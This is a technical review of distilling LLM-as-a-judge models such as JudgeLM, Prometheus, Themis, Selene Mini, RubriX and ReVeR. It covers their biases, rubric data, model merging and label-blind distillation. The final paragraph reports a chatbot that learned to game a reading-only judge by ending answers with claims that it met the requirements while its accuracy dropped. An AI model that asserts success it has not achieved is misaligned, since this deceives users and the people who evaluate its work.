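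Swap augmentation adds a copy of each training example in which the two answers, their scores, and the rationale's mentions of "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2" are swapped. Making these copies requires no further calls to the teacher. Since every answer appears in both positions with the same score, position no longer helps the student predict the verdict. Consistency under swapping rose from 73.45% to 78.89%, and the share of verdicts biased toward the first answer fell from 19.83% to 15.34%.

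Agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.87% to 76.51%, which isn't surprising, because mirroring an example doesn't correct its label. If GPT-4 preferred an answer only because it came first, the mirrored copy trains the student to prefer the same answer in second place. PandaLM's filter removes such examples, but it requires a second call per pair and probably discards many close comparisons. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) similarly found that balancing the order of a list of possible scores removed judges' bias toward certain positions, but detectably improved their correlation with people in only 8 of 12 cases.

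Position bias is still a problem for much stronger models. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of verdicts across four judges. Training on judging data doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the trained judge RRM-7B shifted by 46.2 points on a benchmark when the order changed, while a judge trained with randomised order stayed stable.

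The second problem, which Zhu and colleagues call knowledge bias, is that a small model often lacks the knowledge to answer the question correctly. In one example, the question was which of seven companies make semiconductors and which sell cloud software. The student gave 2 points to a muddled but mostly correct answer and 8 to one that listed Intel and AMD as cloud-software companies. Reference support adds a reference answer to the training prompt and pairs it with the verdict GPT-4 gave when it had the same reference. A student trained this way gave the first answer 8 points and the second 3.

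The third bias is format bias. A student may handle references badly if it was trained without them, or depend on them if it was trained with them. Reference drop addresses this by randomly replacing some training examples that include a reference with versions that don't, so the student is trained on both formats. The table gives agreement with GPT-4.

| Training format | Tested without references | Tested with references |
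| --- | --- | --- |
| Without references | 75.87% | 73.09% |
| With references | 75.69% | 80.15% |
| Reference drop | 76.86% | 80.35% |

Zhu and colleagues describe format bias as a problem in both directions, but their figures show it in only one. The student trained without references did badly when given them, and its consistency dropped to 67.75%. The student trained with references did almost as well without them. Reference drop did best both with and without references, but only by about a point, which could be noise in a single training run.

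The gain from references is larger, more than four points when the formats match. Part of it may arise because GPT-4's verdicts are easier to predict when GPT-4 also had a reference. According to *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a reference helps more when the prompt gives explicit instructions on how to use it, while earlier prompts that simply included one brought only modest improvements.

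### Scores before reasons

JudgeLM writes its two scores on the first line and the rationale after them, so developers who only need the verdict can stop the model after a few tokens. Most of its speed comes from stopping early. The table shows how long the 7B student took to judge 5,000 pairs on Nvidia A100 GPUs.

| | One GPU | Eight GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores and rationales | 6 hours 40 minutes | 50 minutes |
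| Scores only | 24 minutes | 3 minutes |

Zhu and colleagues describe the three-minute run as 133 times faster than PandaLM, which took 6 hours 40 minutes. Using eight GPUs accounts for a factor of eight, though it saves time rather than computation. Leaving out the rationale accounts for the remaining factor of nearly 17. PandaLM also gives its verdict before its rationale, so its users could presumably stop it after the verdict. The 33B student took 15 minutes on the same eight GPUs, five times as long as the 7B one.

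Because a judge might do better if it reasons before deciding, Zhu and colleagues also trained a 7B student to write its explanation before its scores. It agreed with GPT-4 on 75.54% of pairs, compared with 75.87% for the score-first student, and was slightly more consistent (74.39% against 73.45%). They concluded that explaining first reduces position bias without improving agreement much. The bias mostly became more even, with verdicts biased toward the first answer falling from 19.83% to 15.05% and those biased toward the second rising from 6.72% to 10.56%.

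This experiment is a weak test of reasoning, however, because GPT-4 had given its scores before its explanations. The explanation-first student presumably learned to write justifications for verdicts that GPT-4 had already reached. Results for models without judge training are mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent when they had to answer without explaining first, although top models such as DeepSeek-V3 kept their consistency on hard comparisons. In the fact-checking tests in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), Qwen3-8B was right 89.5% of the time with the verdict first and 88.0% with the justification first.

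JudgeLM's fixed format should also make it safer to read the verdict from the probabilities of the first token, a common shortcut, because all its training examples begin with the scores. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that three Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On those pairs, the verdict read from the first token flipped 89.7% of the time when the answers changed places, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish writing. The format is hard to undo, though. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM to reason first, it still began with the scores.

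### More data or a bigger model

To measure the effects of training data and model size, Zhu and colleagues trained twelve students without any of the three remedies and tested them without references. The table gives their agreement with GPT-4.

| Training examples | 7B | 13B | 33B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,500 | 75.87% | 80.61% | 85.38% |
| 10,000 | 78.89% | 83.19% | 87.49% |
| 30,000 | 81.43% | 84.39% | 88.84% |
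| 100,000 | 83.71% | 85.87% | 90.06% |

More data and larger students both helped throughout. Consistency rose too, from 73.45% for the smallest student with the least data to 87.93% for the largest with the most. But the 33B student with 3,500 examples beat the 7B student with 100,000. At four cents per example, the labels would cost about $140 for the 33B student and $4,000 for the 7B student. A developer with a small labelling budget would do better to start with a larger student, provided the higher running cost is acceptable.

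A better base model also helps. With all three remedies in use, agreement without references rose from 81.11% to 83.87% when Zhu and colleagues replaced the 7B Vicuna with Meta's LLaMA2-chat of the same size.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), which trained judges of scientific work by reinforcement learning, later found similar trends. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. It also rose with model size, from 61.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 76.6% at 7 billion and 81.5% at 32 billion, so each doubling added less at larger sizes.

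But much of what JudgeLM learned doesn't require a large language model. Huang and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a text classifier about a twentieth the size of the 7B Vicuna, on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81.30% on JudgeLM's test set, compared with 82.39% for the released JudgeLM-7B. Many of GPT-4's verdicts on these pairs must therefore be predictable from fairly simple features of the text.

The choice of teacher matters as well as the number of labels. Zhu and colleagues compared two students with the same LLaMA-7B base, one trained on PandaLM's 300,000 examples and the other on 3,500 of JudgeLM's. The second agreed with GPT-4 more often, 71.30% of the time compared with 68.61%. The comparison favours the second student because GPT-4 supplied both its training labels and the test labels.

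Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, used JudgeLM's questions and swap augmentation to compare two ways of spending 50,000 labels. The teacher was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the student Gemma-2-9B. One version of the student learned from 5,000 pairs with ten verdicts each, which Li and colleagues turned into a probability for the student to reproduce. The other learned by reinforcement learning from 50,000 pairs with one verdict each. It stated a probability p that the second answer was better and received the reward

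R = 1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the teacher chose the second answer and 0 if it chose the first. Suppose the teacher would choose the second answer 70% of the time. Always stating p = 1 earns 0.70 on average, while stating 0.7 earns 0.79, the highest possible average, so the student learns the teacher's uncertainty even though each label is a single decision.

The version trained on 50,000 pairs matched the teacher's majority verdict on 87.06% of test pairs, and the version trained on 5,000 matched it on 83.14%. The two also differed in training method, so the extra pairs may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that developers should spread their labels over many questions before paying for repeated verdicts on the same ones.

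Zhu and colleagues say the cost of GPT-4's labels is the main obstacle to a larger data set. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) avoids that cost by training without a teacher model, on millions of examples whose correct verdicts are already known.

### The claim to exceed human agreement

Zhu and colleagues state that JudgeLM's agreement exceeds 90% and surpasses agreement between people. The 90% is how often the 33B student matched its teacher, GPT-4, on JudgeLM's own validation questions. The human figure, 82%, is how often people matched each other on the second turn of MT-Bench in a study by Zheng and colleagues. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures how well a student copies its teacher and the other measures agreement between people on different questions and answers.

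JudgeLM's figure includes ties and the 82% does not, so the comparison is unfair to JudgeLM in this respect. With ties included, agreement on that turn was 67%. However, JudgeLM's pairs were probably easier to judge. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in strength between the two chatbots widened. JudgeLM's pairs come from eleven models of uneven quality, plus reference answers, so many of the gaps are likely to be wide.

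The student that reached 90.06% also had none of the three remedies. With all three, the 33B student agreed with GPT-4 on 89.03% of pairs without references and 89.32% with references. These results are still good, since GPT-3.5 agreed with GPT-4 on 73.83% of pairs in the same test without references. They show that a 33B model can reproduce most of GPT-4's verdicts on new questions of a familiar kind.

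The appendix to *JudgeLM* gives much better evidence than the MT-Bench figure because it compares the student, the teacher and a person on the same data. Zhu and colleagues used one annotator's labels on their own benchmark as the standard. JudgeLM-33B matched those labels on 90.72% of items, GPT-4 on 84.48% and a second annotator on 79.82%.

JudgeLM's developers annotated the validation set themselves. They first labelled it without seeing GPT-4's verdicts, but then compared the two and refined the results, which may have pulled the labels toward GPT-4. The comparison also uses one person's labels as the standard, and another annotator's labels might have produced a different ranking. As with GPT-4 on MT-Bench, JudgeLM's lead over the second annotator may only mean that it tends to side with the majority. He et al. demonstrated a related effect with code summaries on which raters disagreed.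 GPT-4-turbo seemed to judge the summaries' content better than the human panel did, but a human rater put in its place showed the same apparent advantage.

### The claim to beat the teacher

Zhu and colleagues also report that JudgeLM can outperform GPT-4 on PandaLM's human-labelled test set. JudgeLM-33B matched the human labels on 75.18% of pairs, while GPT-4 matched them on 66.47%. The 13B student reached 68.97%, and the 7B student was slightly below GPT-4 at 65.07%. None of the students had trained on PandaLM's data. The test set has 999 pairs, so the 33B model's lead of nearly nine points over GPT-4 is too large to be due to chance.

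The problem is GPT-4's score, which Zhu and colleagues copied from *PandaLM*, where Wang and colleagues had run each pair in both orders and counted a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. Their results add up to 330 ties for GPT-4, while people declared only 105. Even if those 330 included all 105 human ties, the other 225 would be errors, so GPT-4 could not have scored above 77.5%. Those 225 make up at least two thirds of its errors. When GPT-4 did choose a winner, it matched the human label at least 83% of the time.

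It is unclear whether Zhu and colleagues applied the same rule to JudgeLM, and the procedure can change scores considerably. When Huang and colleagues reran the test, the released PandaLM-7B scored 68.97%, nearly ten points more than in the original study. A GPT-4 version from November 2023 scored 75.78%, slightly above JudgeLM-33B's 75.18%. Li and colleagues likewise describe their student as better than GPT-4 on this test set, but its score of 73.17% is also below the later GPT-4's. JudgeLM-33B therefore seems roughly level with GPT-4 on these pairs, which would still be impressive for a model that fits on two GPUs.

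JudgeLM-33B was more consistent than its teacher, GPT-4. On the validation set, its verdict stayed the same on 91.36% of pairs when the two answers were swapped, compared with 85.82% for GPT-4. This is a plausible benefit of distillation. GPT-4's order-dependent mistakes favour different answers on different pairs, and after swap augmentation the student can't use position to predict them, so it mainly learns the patterns that hold across many examples. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

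## Prometheus: a student that grades by the user's own rubric

JudgeLM learned a single, general notion of quality. A developer may instead want to know, for example, whether an answer is suitable for a child or formal enough to send to a boss. GPT-4 can usually apply such a criterion when it is described in the prompt. If every training example uses the same criteria, a student can learn to grade without reading them, so it will probably keep grading general quality even when the prompt specifies something else.

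*Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) made the rubric part of the input and varied it across the training data. The student model receives an instruction, an answer to grade, a rubric and a reference answer. It writes feedback, then a score from 1 to 5.

### How GPT-4 wrote the training data

Earlier data sets used generic criteria, so Kim and colleagues built a new one, the Feedback Collection, in four steps. GPT-4 wrote almost all of it.

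1. Write seed rubrics. The researchers wrote 50 by hand, each with a criterion and a description of what earns each score.
2. Multiply them. GPT-4 saw four random seed rubrics, invented a new one and paraphrased it. Repeating this produced 1,000 rubrics.
3. Write instructions. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions that call for the quality in question without mentioning it, each with a reference answer that would earn a 5.
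4. Write answers to order. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five answers, one for each score, and feedback to justify the score. The prompt contained the rubric, the reference answer and the score to aim for.

The resulting dataset had 100,000 examples, with 20,000 for each score. The prompt also included an instruction for GPT-4 to match the length of the reference answer, so that the student couldn't learn to give long answers higher scores.

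The following example comes from Feedback Bench, a test set that the researchers built in the same way.

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction | Explain photosynthesis so that a middle school student could understand it |
| Rubric | Can a non-expert understand the response? (plus a description of each score) |
| Reference answer | An explanation that would earn a 5 |
| Answer to grade | An explanation with terms such as "chloroplasts" and several chemical formulas |
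| Feedback | Decent, with some helpful analogies, but the technical terms could confuse a student |
| Score | 3 |

GPT-4's feedback praises analogies, but the answer contains none. Prometheus also gave this answer a 3, and its feedback correctly noted the lack of analogies.

### Agreement with people

Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus from Meta's Llama-2-Chat, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. To compare the larger version with people, they had crowd workers score 45 answers, each with its own rubric. Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with the workers' scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. With 45 items, the 95% confidence interval for Prometheus runs from roughly 0.82 to 0.94, so the test is too small to distinguish it from GPT-4.

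The workers also preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's in 58.6% of comparisons. They mostly faulted GPT-4 for being vague and Prometheus for being too critical.

The 45 items included no mathematics or programming, where a small model is more likely to miss errors. In one example from the paper, a program that should count how often a given word appears in a file counts every word instead. GPT-4 found the bug but still gave the program a 3. Prometheus called the program correct and efficient and gave it a 5.

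### Answers written to deserve a score

GPT-4 wrote most of the criteria and all the answers and feedback, but it never graded the answers. Each prompt gave a score, and GPT-4 wrote the answer and feedback to fit it. To show how much this matters, the table gives correlations on Feedback Bench, using rubrics that were not in the training data, and on three sets of answers from real chatbots.

| Judge | Feedback Bench | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench | FLASK |
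| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, untrained | 0.450 | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
| GPT-4 | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

On Feedback Bench, the correct score is the one GPT-4 was prompted to target when it wrote the answer. On the other three sets, it is the score GPT-4 gave the finished answer, so GPT-4's own results there only measure how consistently it scores the same answers.

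GPT-4 was asked to write answers that deserved particular scores. When it later graded those answers without being told the intended scores, its grades correlated with them at only 0.743, so many of the answers probably didn't match their intended scores. Prometheus reached 0.860, presumably because it had learned to recognize what GPT-4 writes when asked for a 2 or a 4, a skill that is of little use for grading anyone else's answers.

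An experiment with the 7B student supports this. Kim and colleagues trained a version without rubrics, and its correlation on criteria from the training set fell only from 0.860 to 0.837. It could predict an answer's intended score without the rubric, perhaps from how far the answer departed from the reference. On new criteria, the correlation fell more, from 0.847 to 0.745.

Answers that GPT-4 writes on request are probably easier to grade because their flaws are deliberate. If asked for an unclear answer, GPT-4 is likely to write a competent one and add jargon. A weak chatbot's answer may be clear but partly wrong and slightly off topic, and the judge has to decide how much of that the rubric covers.

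In *PHUDGE*, Deshwal and Chawla (2024) trained a smaller model, Microsoft's Phi-3, on the same data to output only a score. It matched the synthetic scores in Feedback Bench more closely than Prometheus did, with 0.95 on new rubrics, but did worse on real chatbots' answers, with 0.41 on Vicuna Bench and 0.38 on FLASK.

Kim and colleagues instead attribute the drop to their training instructions being long and detailed, while those in the other test sets are short. Both explanations may be right, and these results can't separate their effects.

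The variety of rubrics seems to help. The researchers also trained a Llama-2-Chat 13B on 30,000 real chatbot answers with only 12 broad rubrics. It beat Prometheus by 0.517 to 0.467 on FLASK, which uses the same 12 rubrics. But on Vicuna Bench, where every question has its own rubric, it lost by 0.307 to 0.466.

*RubricBench* (2026) found that judges consistently did worse with rubrics they generated themselves than with rubrics written by people, and that more computation didn't close the gap.

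### Prometheus 2: merging two judges

Prometheus could only score one answer at a time. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) added pairwise judging without collecting new verdicts. Each instruction already had five answers with different scores, which formed ten pairs, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was the winner. GPT-4 only had to write feedback comparing the two answers. This produced 200,000 pairwise examples.

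The obvious next step was to train one student on both kinds of example. Instead, Kim and colleagues trained two students from the same base model, one on each format, and merged them. In its simplest form, merging is a weighted average of every parameter:

θ = α · θ(pointwise) + (1 − α) · θ(pairwise)

If a parameter is 0.30 in the pointwise model and 0.50 in the pairwise one, merging them with α = 0.5 gives 0.40. The merged model is the same size as either original and takes no more compute to run. The released models use a variant called DARE-Linear, which first drops a random part of each student's changes to the base model and enlarges the rest to compensate.

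The base models were Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B, both made by Mistral. The table gives the average correlation with GPT-4 on three pointwise benchmarks and the average accuracy against human choices on three pairwise ones.

| Training | 7B, pointwise | 7B, pairwise | 8x7B, pointwise | 8x7B, pairwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Pointwise only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
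| Pairwise only | – | 72.6% | – | 75.4% |
| Both together | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Two students, merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Training on both formats together made the students worse at pointwise scoring than training on pointwise data alone. Merging did better than either. The 7B model's 0.624 is probably slightly too high, because its FLASK component is identical to the larger model's. Using the FLASK score from the paper's main results gives 0.610, which doesn't change the ranking. Merging's pairwise gain over joint training was negligible for the 7B model and about four points for the larger one.

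The gain from merging seems to come from combining different tasks rather than from an ensemble effect. When Kim and colleagues merged two 7B students trained on the same format with different random seeds, the result was slightly worse than a single student in both formats. They can't fully explain the gain, but their best guess is that the two formats are similar enough to merge without damage and different enough to interfere during joint training.

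On FLASK, the larger Prometheus 2's scores correlated with human scores at 0.555, compared with 0.449 for the original Prometheus 13B and 0.679 for a late-2023 GPT-4. This closes nearly half of the gap between the original Prometheus and GPT-4, though part of the gain comes from a better base model. On MT-Bench, Prometheus 2 matched human votes on 72.0% of pairs without ties, compared with 71.4% for Mixtral without evaluator training.

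Users can supply their own rubric, but Prometheus 2 can only score an answer from 1 to 5 or choose between two answers. Kim and colleagues warn that open judges trained on one or two formats lose the ability to use others.

### Themis: real answers and reusable criteria

Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe Themis, a 14-billion-parameter judge that Alibaba Cloud offers as a service, in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model*. They sorted requests into ten scenarios, such as translation, programming and creative writing, and drew up 81 criteria with GPT-4's help. A separate 7B classifier picks the correct scenario in 93.1% of test cases. The judge's prompt then includes the criteria for that scenario, so users don't have to write a rubric themselves.

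Hu and colleagues generated instructions in two ways so that they could control how many each scenario received. For seven scenarios, a model wrote questions based on Wikipedia passages. This worked poorly for mathematics, programming and reading comprehension, so for those a model acted as an examiner and wrote a question for a given subject, audience and difficulty.

Unlike Prometheus, Themis learned from real answers, written by five models of varying strength and graded by GPT-4. But real grades are unevenly distributed. In an early version, 56% of GPT-4's scores were 4s, and the student gave far too many 4s. Discarding some of the examples scored 4 reduced the student's average error from 1.07 to 0.91 points, close to GPT-4's 0.87.

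Hu and colleagues tested the finished judge, Themis, against human scores, counting an exact match as 1 and a miss by one point as 0.25. On instructions generated the same way as the training data, Themis averaged 0.582 and GPT-4 averaged 0.590. The gap was wider on real users' instructions, where Themis averaged 0.559 and GPT-4 averaged 0.595, but the base model without this training averaged only 0.366.

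Training on more of GPT-4's grades didn't reliably help Themis. With randomly chosen data, its performance peaked at 800 examples, while JudgeLM kept improving up to 100,000. One likely reason is that JudgeLM was measured on agreement with its teacher and Themis on agreement with people, and a student's grades can keep getting closer to its teacher's without getting closer to people's. When the data was selected by difficulty, Themis improved up to 3,200 examples, where it scored 0.410 on a combined measure, compared with 0.401 for the full set of 14,010. That difference is small enough to be noise. *R3* (2025), an open judge that accepts any rubric, also supports selecting data carefully over adding more. It matched or beat many rivals with a filtered data set about a tenth the size of theirs.

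Themis's first users soon asked to use their own criteria. Hu and colleagues added support for this without further calls to GPT-4 by altering their existing examples. They paraphrased the criteria, removed some at random and recalculated the overall score, and converted scores to other scales, such as pass/fail or 1 to 10. This also slightly improved agreement with people, perhaps because the student could no longer memorise a fixed prompt. However, paraphrasing doesn't create new criteria, so these examples teach the student less about unfamiliar criteria than Prometheus's 1,000 rubrics do.

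### Selene Mini: arguments for the right and wrong verdict

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) presents an 8B judge built on Llama 3.1 that doesn't depend on a teacher's verdicts. Its developers collected 577,000 examples from 16 public data sets that already contained verdicts. For each example, a language model wrote two critiques, one arguing for the correct verdict and one for a wrong verdict. If the correct score was 2, for instance, the wrong one would be 4 or 5. The developers discarded examples in which the critique meant to support the correct verdict contradicted it.

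The developers trained the student with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the correct critique and verdict:

L = L(DPO) + α · L(correct output)

DPO alone only increases the gap in likelihood between the correct and incorrect outputs, which can happen even if both become less likely. The second loss term keeps the correct output likely. In 30% of the examples, the output was a verdict without a critique, so the training covered verdicts with and without critiques.

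On three pointwise benchmarks, Selene Mini's average correlation with the reference scores was 0.648, about the same as the 0.640 of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 0.468 without any judge training, nearly matching the 0.477 of Prometheus 2 7B, which has an older base model. Selene Mini also matched expert labels more often than Llama 3.1 8B did on financial questions (71.7% against 66.4%) and medical dialogues (74% against 64%). But the training lowered accuracy on long-form question answering from 73.0% to 68.8%.

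### Rubric judges in 2026

The Feedback Collection is still in use. Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, took about two thirds of their 34,261 training examples from it for an open 8B judge that writes no text. RubriX converts the answer and each level of the rubric into vectors, then compares them:

pₖ = exp(100 · cos(x, ℓₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(100 · cos(x, ℓⱼ))

Here x is the vector for the answer together with its question and criterion, ℓₖ is the vector for level k, and cos measures how closely their directions match. If one level has a similarity of 0.80 and another 0.78, the first is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The level vectors can be stored and reused, so a judgment takes about 28 milliseconds however long the rubric is. But the model processes the answer and the rubric level separately, which makes it harder to check a specific fact.

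Paramasivam and Rajkumar also generated 8,039 examples and added a check that the Feedback Collection lacks. A second grader scored each answer without knowing its intended level, and they kept only the answers whose score matched that level. This removes answers that missed their intended level, though it probably removes difficult borderline cases too.

Like Prometheus, RubriX did well on new rubrics of a familiar kind, but that success didn't carry over to real use. On new rubrics from the same sources, RubriX chose the correct level 75.4% of the time. Jev, a hosted model from TypeSafe that also returns probabilities instead of text, did so 57.1% of the time, and an untrained Qwen3-8B 49.8%. But Jev was the most accurate of the three on six of eight sets of human labels. BiGGen Bench is the closest to Prometheus's original purpose, because people scored its answers using a separate rubric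 for each question. There, RubriX's correlation with human scores was 0.434, below the untrained Qwen3-8B's 0.527.

General-purpose models of Jev's type, called decision models, are now strong competitors for this job. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the best open ones match Jev's accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Decider, an open 27B model from Perplexity, with three inexpensive LLM judges on nine sets of human-labelled criteria. Decider was significantly better in 8 of the 27 comparisons and worse in 5. But on every set with graded levels, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels, so high agreement with another model is weak evidence that a rubric judge applies the criterion as people would.

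### The reference answer

Prometheus also needs a reference answer for each question, which is more work for the user than writing a rubric. It depends heavily on this answer. Without it, the correlation between the larger Prometheus 2 model's scores and human scores on FLASK fell from 0.555 to 0.411, while GPT-4's fell only from 0.679 to 0.616. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found the same dependence in newer small models grading exam questions. With a full rubric, their scores were highly consistent, but removing the official answer cut reliability from 0.888 to 0.628.

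A strong model can write the reference once per question, and a cheap judge can then use it to grade every answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 as the writer and 14 decision models as judges. All 14 improved substantially on JudgeBench's tests of correctness, and the weakest, Kev-4B, rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. Eleven of the 14 were statistically indistinguishable from Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning.

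Reference answers help less when a question has many good answers. Hu and colleagues found that they clearly improved Themis's grading of factual and mathematical questions but had little effect on its grading of open-ended ones, and sometimes made it worse. In Subramanian's tests on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers, checking against a reference answer reduced Jev's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%.

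## Copying the teacher's reasoning as well as its verdicts

Developers who copy a judge must decide whether to train the student to reproduce the teacher's rationales or only its verdicts. A student that writes its reasons first can work through an item before deciding, which should help most when a criterion involves counting or calculation. But it must generate hundreds or even thousands of extra tokens for every verdict.

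### Four training sets from one item

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) discusses a request for a college recommendation in which the letter p must appear at least 15 times. Neither answer names a college, but answer A contains 16 p's and answer B only 13, so the expert label is A. Suppose a teacher judges this pair three times.

| Output | Rationale | Verdict |
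| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A has 16 p's and B has 13 | A |
| 2 | A sounds friendlier | A |
| 3 | A has 12 p's and B has 15 | B |

The developers can turn these outputs into four different training sets:

- Verdicts alone. The student learns to output the letters, or just the majority verdict, A.
- Verdicts with rationales. The student learns to reproduce all three outputs, including the mistaken one.
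- Rejection sampling. The developers discard output 3 because its verdict contradicts the label, and fine-tune the student on the other two.
- Pairs for DPO. The developers match output 1 or 2 with output 3 and train the student to prefer the correct one.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the last two as common recipes when the correct verdict is known. Both can keep examples with bad reasoning. Output 2 stays in the data because its verdict is right, although friendliness has nothing to do with the requirement. A teacher that guesses between two answers passes this filter half the time.

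Supervised fine-tuning also gives every token equal weight. If a rationale has 300 tokens and the verdict has one, the student spends most of its training on the teacher's wording. DPO puts more emphasis on the difference between a right and a wrong judgment. Its loss is

L = −log σ(β · [log(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

Here x is the item, y⁺ is the correct output and y⁻ is the wrong one. The student is p, p₀ is the same model before DPO, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), and β sets how much each change in probability affects the loss. Before training, p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of output 1 by 2 and lowers that of output 3 by 3, the bracket becomes 5. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.47.

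### Label-blind distillation

A teacher that already knows the right verdict can write a convincing rationale without checking the answer. If the prompt says that A is correct, the teacher can assert that A has enough p's without counting them. A student trained on such rationales would learn to do the same, but it won't have the label to rely on when it judges new answers. JudgeLM's explanation-first student had a similar problem, because it was trained on explanations that GPT-4 had written after its scores.

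Liu and Wang's remedy is label-blind distillation, in which the teacher sees only what the student will see. They used it to train ReVeR, a judge that consists of two small models. One reads the instruction and writes a rubric. The other scores one answer at a time against that rubric and can run short Python programs, for example to count words. A rubric contains hard rules, which score 0 or 1, and principles, which score from 0 to 100. The total is

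S = sum of hard-rule scores + (average principle score) / 101

The second term is always below 1, so the principles affect which answer scores higher only when both satisfy the same number of hard rules. In the college example, answer A satisfied three of the four hard rules and scored 10 on the only principle, for a total of 3.10. Answer B satisfied two and scored 0, for a total of 2.00.

The training data starts from triples of an instruction x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, generates three things:

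(z, R) ~ T(· | x)

τ⁺ ~ T(· | x, y⁺, R)

τ⁻ ~ T(· | x, y⁻, R)

The symbol ~ means "sampled from", and the prompt contains only what stands to the right of the bar. The teacher T first writes its reasoning z and a rubric R from the instruction alone. It then judges each answer in a separate session, producing the judgments τ⁺ and τ⁻, which include any programs it ran. Only afterwards do Liu and Wang use the label, in an acceptance rule:

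accept if the rubric and both judgments are well-formed and S⁺ > S⁻

Each accepted triple yields three training examples. The rubric writer learns to produce z and R from x. The judge learns to produce τ⁺ from x, y⁺ and R, and τ⁻ from x, y⁻ and R. The judge doesn't learn to predict what the programs print, because a Python interpreter supplies that output when the judge runs.

The teacher had one attempt at each of 41,388 triples. The 30,310 that passed (73.2%) gave the same number of rubrics and 60,620 judgments. Among the rejected triples, 74.2% had the two answers in the wrong order, 19.5% were ties and 6.3% were malformed. The acceptance rate was highest on UltraFeedback (83.1%), whose labels come from AI feedback, and lowest on HelpSteer3 (67.9%), where people chose the better answer.

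The rule can't remove lucky guesses. About 8,200 triples came out in the wrong order. If the teacher was guessing at random on all of them, roughly as many guesses came out right and stayed in the data, where they would make up 27% of the total. The real share is probably lower, because some of the wrong orderings must come from consistent mistakes by the teacher or errors in the labels.

Both students started from Qwen3.5-4B. The table shows how often each system scored the preferred answer higher, with ties counted as errors.

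| System | Average of 11 tests | Instruction following (IFEval) | Reasoning (JudgeBench) | Knowledge (JudgeBench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 57.0% | 70.7% | 53.5% | 51.3% |
| ReVeR, distilled | 68.1% | 81.4% | 71.6% | 59.3% |
| Teacher | 71.7% | 82.2% | 81.9% | 69.2% |

Distillation closed about three quarters of the gap to the teacher on average. It closed nearly all of the gap on IFEval, which tests requirements a program can check, such as word limits, but less than half on knowledge questions. This is probably because a small model can learn from examples when to write a counting program, but 60,000 judgments cover only a tiny part of what the teacher knows.

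Liu and Wang didn't train a version on rationales written with the label in view, so we can't tell from their results how much label-blindness itself contributes. The closest evidence is their comparison of generated rubrics with ones that experts wrote for the same prompts. They measured the match with F1, which combines the share of expert criteria that a rubric covers with the share of its own criteria that match an expert's. ReVeR scored 32.1 on chat prompts and 46.3 on instruction following, while Rubric-ARM, an 8B system that learned its rubrics from contrasts between good and bad answers, scored 23.6 and 34.9. The two systems also differ in their base models and training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

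In a second experiment, Liu and Wang used the label as a reward instead of a filter. They trained the distilled rubric writer further, giving each rubric 1 point if it led the judge to prefer the right answer and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but F1 fell to 27.0 on chat and 38.1 on instruction following. Rewarding the model for separating two particular answers evidently didn't ensure that it learned what the task requires. The new rubrics more often left out explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added generic qualities such as accuracy.

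The programs helped when Liu and Wang used the judges to train a chatbot. After training with Rubric-ARM, which judges by reading alone, the chatbot ended 56 of its 541 IFEval answers by claiming to meet the requirements, up from 1 before training. Its accuracy under the strictest scoring fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. With ReVeR as the judge instead, accuracy rose to 76.0% and only 2 answers contained such claims.

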